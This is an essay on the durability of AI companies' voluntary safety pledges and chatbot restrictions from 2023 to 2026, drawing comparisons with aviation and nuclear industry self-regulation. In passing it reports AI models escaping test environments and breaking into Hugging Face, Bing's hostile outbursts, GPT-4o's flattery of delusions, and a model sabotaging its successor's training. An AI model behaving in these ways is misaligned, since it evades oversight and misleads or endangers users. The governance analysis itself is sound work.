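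Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government also pool safety data in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1997. The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) attributes much of the industry's progress to this shared data and to an understanding that airlines do not compete on safety. Both programmes were still active in 2025, when the pilots' union ALPA (2025) discussed how AI might help review the reports.

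This may work because, in the illustrative model of a developer's perceived risk, frequent enough alarms keep a precaution in place permanently. Serious crashes are too rare to do that, but reports of small errors arrive constantly. Many minor reports could also make people complacent, as frequent harmless escapes might in an AI company. Much depends on whether somebody investigates the reports and acts on them.

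Employees would probably report less if a regulator could use every report against them. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the European Union's rules on reporting AI incidents by separating reporting from liability and having independent bodies investigate, as aviation does. Separating reporting from liability may, however, make it harder for victims to hold anyone responsible.

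### Do the lessons carry over to AI?

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), a paper from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. It uses them to make two recommendations to national regulators and five to industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up in 2023. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can help govern advanced AI, because the companies have the expertise and resources to deal with new risks, and that this need not burden them too heavily.

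Safety improved greatly in both aviation and nuclear power, so they are favourable cases. Chemical companies also had expertise, money and a well-organised trade association, but their programme failed to reduce pollution for at least a decade. Anyone drawing lessons from INPO has to explain this difference, and Rees's conditions are a good place to start.

The first condition, a small number of companies, holds fairly well for AI. A handful of developers train the most advanced models, fewer than the 22 members of INPO and far fewer than the 180 chemical companies. New companies can undermine this, as the reactor start-ups show, and developers in other countries may not want to join an American group.

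Competition is a greater obstacle. A nuclear plant rarely loses customers to one with better safety, and under the old system of regulated prices utilities hardly competed at all. INPO survived the deregulation of American electricity markets, so competition does not necessarily destroy such a body. But AI developers are racing for the same customers, and delay can be expensive. RAND, which examined seven sets of security rules from American industries, notes that competitive pressure raises doubts about whether self-regulation by AI companies is adequate.

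Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that American antitrust law may deter developers from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly do good. A body that punished members for releasing a model too early would face greater legal risk than one that only collected incident reports. The chemical association faced a similar problem.

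AI developers share a reputation to a lesser degree than nuclear operators do. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted the revival of nuclear power that many had expected in the United States, although no American plant was involved. AI companies do face public distrust of AI in general, but when Grok praised Hitler in 2025, users could choose another chatbot. A company may even gain from a rival's incident. A catastrophe would probably damage the whole industry, but companies would have to act on that possibility in advance, and the nuclear industry began to do so only after Three Mile Island.

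AI also lacks a regulator comparable to the NRC, which can inspect any plant and shut it down. The reporting laws in California and the European Union give officials some information, but a developer that ignored its peers would have much less to fear than a nuclear utility does. A voluntary AI group therefore looks more like Responsible Care than INPO, unless something else fills the regulator's role.

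Insurance requirements could encourage caution. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), some researchers have looked to nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident and often requires insurance. Without such rules, the risk of a very large loss may not make a company more careful. The blogger aashishreddy explains that once the damage from an accident would exceed everything a company owns, further safety spending no longer reduces what the company itself can expect to pay. American law addresses this in nuclear power by making all reactor owners contribute if the damage from a major accident exceeds one operator's insurance, which also gives each owner a financial interest in the safety of the others' plants.

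Safety and profit may coincide less often in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor that runs safely also produces more electricity, and in Tsoy's model of chatbots for businesses there is a similar incentive to reduce everyday errors. But preventing the rare escape of an AI system from its test environment brings in no revenue, and refusing dangerous requests can drive customers away. An AI version of INPO might therefore easily make products more reliable but struggle to make developers delay a dangerous model.

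Evaluators would also need to know what to measure. INPO tracks emergency reactor shutdowns and radiation doses, and the chemical researchers used a federal database of emissions. AI has no agreed measure of how close a model came to causing serious harm, and incident counts depend heavily on press coverage. Reactors also change slowly enough for visitors from one plant to recognise good practice at another, while a safety test for one AI model may be out of date when the next appears.

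Sharing near misses looks easier to copy than peer ratings, because it requires less of competitors. Anthropic found its own three break-outs only after OpenAI disclosed one in July 2026. If AI companies had shared a confidential reporting system like the airlines', Anthropic's staff might have reported the break-outs when they happened, and OpenAI could have checked its test environment before July.

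## Written safety pledges by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

The safety pledges AI companies made in 2023 grew mainly out of new capabilities and public warnings, whereas INPO and Responsible Care each grew out of a disaster. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and about a week later the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. In May the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. There had been AI incidents, including the Bing chatbot's outbursts in February, but none on the scale of Bhopal or Three Mile Island.

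If alarm about AI fades as it does after a flood, pledges made when alarm was high should weaken over time. Several did, but it is hard to tell whether fading alarm was the reason, because competition between the companies intensified over the same years and American politics turned against regulation.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with each other and with governments, reward people who report flaws, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can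 and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The July version applied only to models more powerful than anything then available, which would have exempted a company that never caught up with the leaders. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

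In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they divided the promise on research into societal risks into four questions, about trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. They then looked for evidence on each indicator for all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

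The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%, equivalent to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. On six of the eight promises, at least one company scored 100%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple.

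A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences, and only the promise on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that some signatories build few models of their own. The 17% is therefore probably too low as a measure of how well companies guard their weights, though it does show that outsiders can check little of this.

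The study scored the companies only once, 17 months after the first ones signed, so the scores cannot show whether the promises weakened over time. They also cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did, since a company may have been testing its models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, listing what they did to meet it.

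The next White House agreement did follow an incident. On 29 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to read the results. The monitoring is meant, among other things, to stop models from hacking into systems, as OpenAI's model had done.

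Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains that it has no legal force and sets no penalties. The companies were already taking or had promised some of its measures, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. An outside audit is easier to verify than most of the 2023 promises, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn little more than before.

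### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Also in July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead the team.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Later that month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had never come close to providing the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing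 resources to safety efforts across the company.

Altman presented this as the same promise, but it was a different one, because "safety efforts" can include filtering harmful requests to a product already on sale, which is very different from research on controlling future systems. The original wording also left unclear whether the team would get the full 20% at once or a share of it each year. And because the 20% applied to computing power secured by mid-2023, it would shrink as a share of the total as the company added more. If the total grew fivefold, the original 20% would be 4% of it.

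According to Fortune's account, this precaution was never carried out fully enough to weaken later. The people who wanted it lost an internal contest for chips within ten months, while OpenAI was competing hard to release products. OpenAI has published no figures that would let anyone check either version of the promise.

### How much the companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023. It scores developers out of 100 on how transparent they are about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use their models.

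| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the StarCoder project) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 (IBM) |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose in the second edition and fell in the third, partly because the method changed. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and the average company disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 indicators, which accounts for most of the 21-point increase. The researchers then made the third edition harder, with new indicators on how developers acquire data and monitor use, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Some companies probably did become more secretive, but comparing the same companies on the same questions would be a better test than comparing averages.

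### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model can do something dangerous, such as give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic must have a stricter set of safeguards in place. These sets are called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined, planning to fill them in when it knew more.

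Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would have to pause if a model was about to cross a threshold and the safeguards were not ready.

According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a footnote in the original Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competition. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

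Anthropic also made smaller changes. According to its list of versions (Anthropic, 2026), the company finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the October 2024 version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said that a short interval led to rushed testing. In May 2025, the same month it first put ASL-3 into effect, the company amended its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only those working for a foreign state.

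But Anthropic did build classifiers to meet the policy's ASL-3 standard. These are separate AI systems that scan requests and answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Test results rather than an incident prompted the work, and the safeguards were still in place when the company rewrote its policy in 2026.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026.

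| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | An implied duty to pause | A promise to delay in two special cases |
| ASL-3 safeguards | In force from May 2025 | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at a higher capability level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Threshold for AI that does AI research | Could replace an entry-level researcher, with a more demanding threshold above it | Could compress two years of past AI progress into one |
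| Reporting | Documents on individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models |
| Future plans | Levels sketched in advance | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals |

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the two special cases. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the new threshold for AI research. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, because it would then lose little by waiting. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will also delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

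These promises resemble the pacing outcome in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and secrecy weakens them in the same way. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. The promise to match careful rivals does not apply if even one competitor is careless or merely secretive.

Anthropic also changed which risks its policy covers. It added sabotage, such as an AI system with access to sensitive assets tampering with the training of its successors. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to hacking, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and guess that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to cause a catastrophe. Five months later, OpenAI's break-in and Anthropic's discovery of its own three break-outs made hacking by AI models the industry's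 most urgent safety problem.

### Why Anthropic said it had to change

In a post on the day of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The main one was a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted carefully but nobody gains by doing so alone. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic was preparing for this situation, which it acknowledged in the policy had not yet arisen.

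Anthropic had also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but hardly anyone is persuaded when it is unclear whether a model has crossed one.

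Some safeguards may also be more than any single company can achieve alone. RAND's scale for the security of model weights goes up to level 5, which would stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that level "currently not possible". Anthropic added that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the government help the company had counted on was not coming.

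Williams and Freund report a further reason. Anthropic had an incentive not to acknowledge that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. An episode from the same month shows how this incentive could affect its decisions. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and rested on subjective judgments. Two weeks later it abolished that threshold. In its favour, Anthropic had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by such models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

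### What critics objected to, and GovAI's verdict

Williams and Freund work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was "rather negative", and they set out the objections at some length.

A company that publicly promised to pause and then deployed a model without the promised safeguards would have faced bad press and possibly action by regulators. If Anthropic instead says in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptable but that it will go ahead anyway, the reaction will probably be weaker. An actual pause would also have been convincing evidence that the company believed the danger was serious, because it would have meant giving up revenue.

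The change also gave people less reason to believe Anthropic's new promises, because many had understood the earlier one as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Under the new policy, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Outside review of a Risk Report is required only in narrow circumstances.

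Williams and Freund nevertheless came to a more positive view. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exit clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else in return. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and partly because no other developer explained in a structured way why it was going ahead. They said the final verdict would depend on what Anthropic and its rivals did next.

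The record since then is mixed but not bad. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of its Roadmap goals, though one was only to launch security research projects. A harder goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this in October, almost three months early, but Anthropic graded the result itself. It has also allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board, to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

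The strongest objection may be Williams and Freund's, which used Anthropic's own argument against it. If the problem is collective action, they reasoned, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. Amodei did so in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model that month, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger. The company therefore held back after deleting its general promise to do so, though a major incident had happened by then, and a promise might have made it hold back earlier.

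### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. The new version concerns severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have them during development, and it must stop developing the model further until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

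Under the new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may also reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

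These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which set no minimum level. But they are weakest when a rival is most reckless, which is when they matter most. If a rival has already released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, a second such model adds comparatively little risk, so OpenAI can more easily conclude that matching the rival part of the way makes no meaningful difference. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival on safeguards also makes OpenAI's minimum depend on the industry's least careful company. The requirement to announce the change is a better protection, because outsiders would at least know about it.

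At the same time, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm and needs society-wide solutions, and that other company rules would cover it. OpenAI also dropped a dedicated programme for spotting unforeseen kinds of risk, which had been part of its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*.

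The document became stronger in other respects. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch called it clearly better than the old one, especially because it addressed the risk of a model misbehaving while OpenAI used it internally. But the blogger also called it "totally inadequate" as a commitment, because it rarely specifies how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

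The rule about stopping development faced its first serious test in August 2026. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company attributed its tighter safeguards to this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The break-in and the capability evidence came within weeks of each other, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which mattered more. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which suggests that it would have done some rewriting without the break-in.

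### Changes without an explanation

Anthropic and OpenAI published reasons for most of their changes, but other companies did not always do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy earlier than 3.0. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

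Two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare the versions. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it had dropped that commitment. It had also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations to a statement that it "may" do so.

The third version of Google DeepMind's safety pledge was vaguer than the second in several places. The second version set the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at a substantial acceleration, for example a doubling, compared with 2020 to 2024. The third measures the acceleration only against "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". For the first time, it allowed itself to consider, when deciding whether to release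 a model, how much risk the model adds compared with rivals' models.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, but they caution that a company can simplify a public document while its internal practice stays the same or improves. California's law on frontier AI, which was meant to make companies keep their promises, may also have made some of those promises vaguer. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a company breaks its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will".

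### Fear, competition or politics

Fading fear fits the dates poorly. If the alarm of May 2023 had halved every six months, only a sixteenth would have been left in May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, which took a great deal of effort to build. If the alarm had faded as slowly as it did among flooded homeowners, roughly three quarters would have remained in early 2026, which is hardly enough of a decline to explain why the promise to pause disappeared. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises for the future, whereas under the feedback model, precautions that cost money every day should be the first to go.

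This argument has a gap, because nobody has measured how worried the executives were. The companies' documents describe growing danger, but a company that had stopped worrying would be unlikely to admit it. A company would also find it more comfortable to blame its rivals than to admit it had promised too much.

Competition is a better explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added or widened provisions about rivals between October 2024 and September 2025, and Leike blamed the priority given to products for the fate of the superalignment team. Competition had also encouraged companies to adopt safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within months of Anthropic's, and a dozen companies had them by 2026. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the employers they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those employers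 then became more interested in the practices. A written framework helps with recruitment and places few demands on a company in its first year, but the demands grow when a model approaches a threshold.

This may explain when the companies revised their pledges. Competition alone does not, because they were rivals throughout. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet it, and dropped a research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out having crossed it. OpenAI was rewriting its framework when a model came close to the Critical level. In the illustrative model's terms, the companies made their promises when the relative cost was near zero and revised them when it rose.

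Politics probably made it harder for companies to resist competitive pressure. Anthropic had written its policy in the hope that governments would eventually impose rules on every developer, and President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. But Anthropic had widened its exit clause three months earlier, before the election. California, New York and the European Union, by contrast, began to require companies to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them.

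It is unclear why xAI and Google DeepMind changed their pledges. Neither gave reasons, and the changes followed no obvious incident or threshold. Google DeepMind's new provision on rivals suggests competition was a factor, but nothing comparable explains why xAI stopped promising outside tests.

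## Chatbot restrictions tightened and relaxed

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's practice changes when its written pledges do. Changes to a chatbot's restrictions are easier to track, because users notice when a feature disappears and many complain until it returns. In 2023 Microsoft began loosening its limits on the Bing chatbot four days after imposing them. In 2025, about a month after tightening restrictions on ChatGPT, OpenAI promised to relax some of them. Eleven months later, it had still not made the most publicised change.

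### Bing's five-turn limit

Microsoft released its new Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, to a test group in early February 2023. The testers were in more than 169 countries, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*. They soon posted screenshots of disturbing conversations. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* describes one in which the chatbot called a user an enemy and asked them to stop talking to it, and another in which it described itself as perfect. Researchers and journalists also got it to reveal internal information. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*.

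Microsoft had set no limits at launch. On 17 February it capped each conversation at 5 turns and each user at 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It then raised the caps repeatedly:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
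| Later in March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The last two dates come from Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

A rough measure of the cap's strictness is 1 divided by the number of turns it allows, which is zero when there is no limit. By this measure, the cap had lost half its original strictness after 19 days and three quarters after 36. By June, one sixth remained. The illustrative developer's perceived risk takes six months to halve, so Microsoft initially relaxed the cap about nine times as fast.

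By Microsoft's account, the cap had little effect on most users. Microsoft said that the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the 1% figure is a poor guide to how many people the conversation limit affected, because it cut off everyone who wanted a sixth turn. Those users complained on social media, and in its notice of the first increase, reposted as *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, Microsoft mentioned that many of them had asked for longer chats.

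User complaints therefore came before the first increase, and four days was little time to fix a model. The later increases may have followed better safeguards. On 8 March, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi credited "steady progress with quality of experience", but Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) notes that he gave no specifics. The small steps are consistent with Microsoft testing how the chatbot behaved at each length, since a company that had stopped worrying could have removed the cap altogether. But without test results, nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the chatbot had improved or the embarrassment had faded.

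### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Users soon reported that the chatbot praised almost any idea they shared, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) notes that it even supported delusions and destructive plans.

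OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the error in unusual detail. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

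The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It gave more weight to the users' ratings and released the update. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

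Withdrawing the update cost OpenAI little beyond embarrassment, since it already had an earlier version to go back to. The changes it promised to its release process were potentially more expensive. It said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, invented facts and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only testers' impressions and usage figures looked good;
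- add sycophancy to its release tests;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

Keeping the first promise could mean holding back a model that users like, as they had liked this one.

Seventeen months later, in late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The 2025 promise required this. But the Hugging Face break-in had become public only two months earlier, and OpenAI had just paused some training, so it may well have stopped the release without the promise. If OpenAI blocked a release when there had been no recent incident, that would be better evidence that the promise had lasted.

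### Restrictions for users in distress

The measures OpenAI took in autumn 2025 followed more serious harm, the suicide of a 16-year-old after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The teenager's family sued the company. In September OpenAI announced that it would restrict ChatGPT's answers to anyone its systems judged to be under 18, according to Babel's *OpenAI відклала випуск «дорослого режиму» для ChatGPT*. OpenAI also introduced controls that let parents switch off the chatbot's memory and chat history, and get a notification when OpenAI's systems detected that their child was in acute distress. The Decoder reports that OpenAI told CNN it had updated the model in October to recognise crises and calm the conversation.

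According to OpenAI figures from that October, reported by the Cyberbullying Research Center, about 560,000 users a week showed signs consistent with psychosis or mania, and more than 1.2 million discussed suicide. These groups made up about 0.07% and 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered at least 800 million. The figures do not measure how often ChatGPT worsened users' mental health, and OpenAI disputes the families' allegations that it did.

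In the middle of the same month, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions, saying the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and now had new tools. Users would be able to choose a more human-like personality, and from December verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica, under the principle "treat adult users like adults".

The announcement came only about a month after the new limits for minors, so OpenAI had had little time to find out whether its safeguards worked. Adults would get more freedom while minors kept the stricter version, so the plan depended on telling the two groups apart. A single measure of precaution would not show that OpenAI was tightening some restrictions while loosening others.

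### Grok and the undressing images

Meanwhile xAI was facing a scandal over the kind of content OpenAI planned to allow. Around the start of 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, were prompting Grok to "digitally undress" people in photos. They could tag Grok in public posts, which helped the trend spread, according to Shrivastava in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. Most of the people in the images were women, many had not consented, and researchers reported that some appeared to be minors.

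Pressure from regulators led X to restrict Grok's image editing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. Within days, X said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, also says that bans in some regions and threats of legal action forced xAI to make changes.

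The restriction removed something that many users plainly wanted and went against xAI's reputation for permissiveness. It is unclear how much revenue it cost xAI or how long the limits lasted. In late March Thubron still described Grok as famous for its "Spicy mode" and looser safeguards, so xAI had limited one use of the product without making it strict in general.

xAI had more reason to keep this restriction than Microsoft had to keep the Bing cap. A country that has blocked a service once can do so again, whether or not the public is still angry. If xAI later loosened the limits anyway, the likeliest reasons would be that regulators had lost interest or that users had moved to a rival.

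### Why adult mode never launched

OpenAI did not launch "adult mode", which would allow erotica in ChatGPT, in December as planned. Altman had sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on the core product, and the launch slipped to the first quarter of 2026. In January the company extended age prediction, which estimates from a user's behaviour whether they are under 18, to ChatGPT worldwide. In March it postponed adult mode again. A spokesperson said that other work mattered more to more users, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

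Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely, saying it wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding (Malay Mail, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot amid rising safety and reputational concerns*, 2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the restrictions on erotic content still applied and that OpenAI had set no new date.

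OpenAI had good safety reasons to stop its plan for an erotic chatbot. Its advisory council on wellbeing had unanimously warned against the launch, and one expert feared a "sexy suicide coach", according to press reports collected in Ta Nea's *Η OpenAI παγώνει το σχέδιο για ερωτικό chatbot* (2026). The age prediction system also mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president, had told colleagues that the protections for children were too weak. OpenAI dismissed her in February for reasons it says were unrelated.

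But OpenAI also had commercial reasons. It was preparing for a possible stock market listing, cutting costs, and shifting its focus to programming tools and business customers, where Anthropic was a strong competitor. It closed its video app, Sora, in the same week. Some investors thought the revenue from erotica was too small to justify the reputational risk. Thubron suggests that xAI's troubles over Grok gave these investors good reason to worry, though OpenAI itself did not cite Grok.

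In the illustrative model's terms, the restriction had a low relative cost because keeping it meant giving up a fairly minor product. It is impossible to tell from the record whether OpenAI would have listened to its advisers if adult mode had promised billions of dollars. It is also unclear how far OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT in other ways after Altman's announcement. A gradual change in a chatbot's tone or refusal rate has no launch date, and users notice it much less easily than a missing feature.

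The restrictions on minors also affected some adults. Tom's Guide reports complaints from users whom OpenAI's age-prediction system had wrongly classed as teenagers. OpenAI kept the system but lets adults correct the error by confirming their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

### More restrictions for teenagers

While adult mode stalled, OpenAI kept adding protections for minors. In December 2025 it added rules for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). By July 2026 ChatGPT was giving the teenage version to anyone whose age was in doubt, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*. On 18 August OpenAI combined these measures in ChatGPT for Teens, which suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three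 hours and lets families set hours when the chatbot is unavailable.

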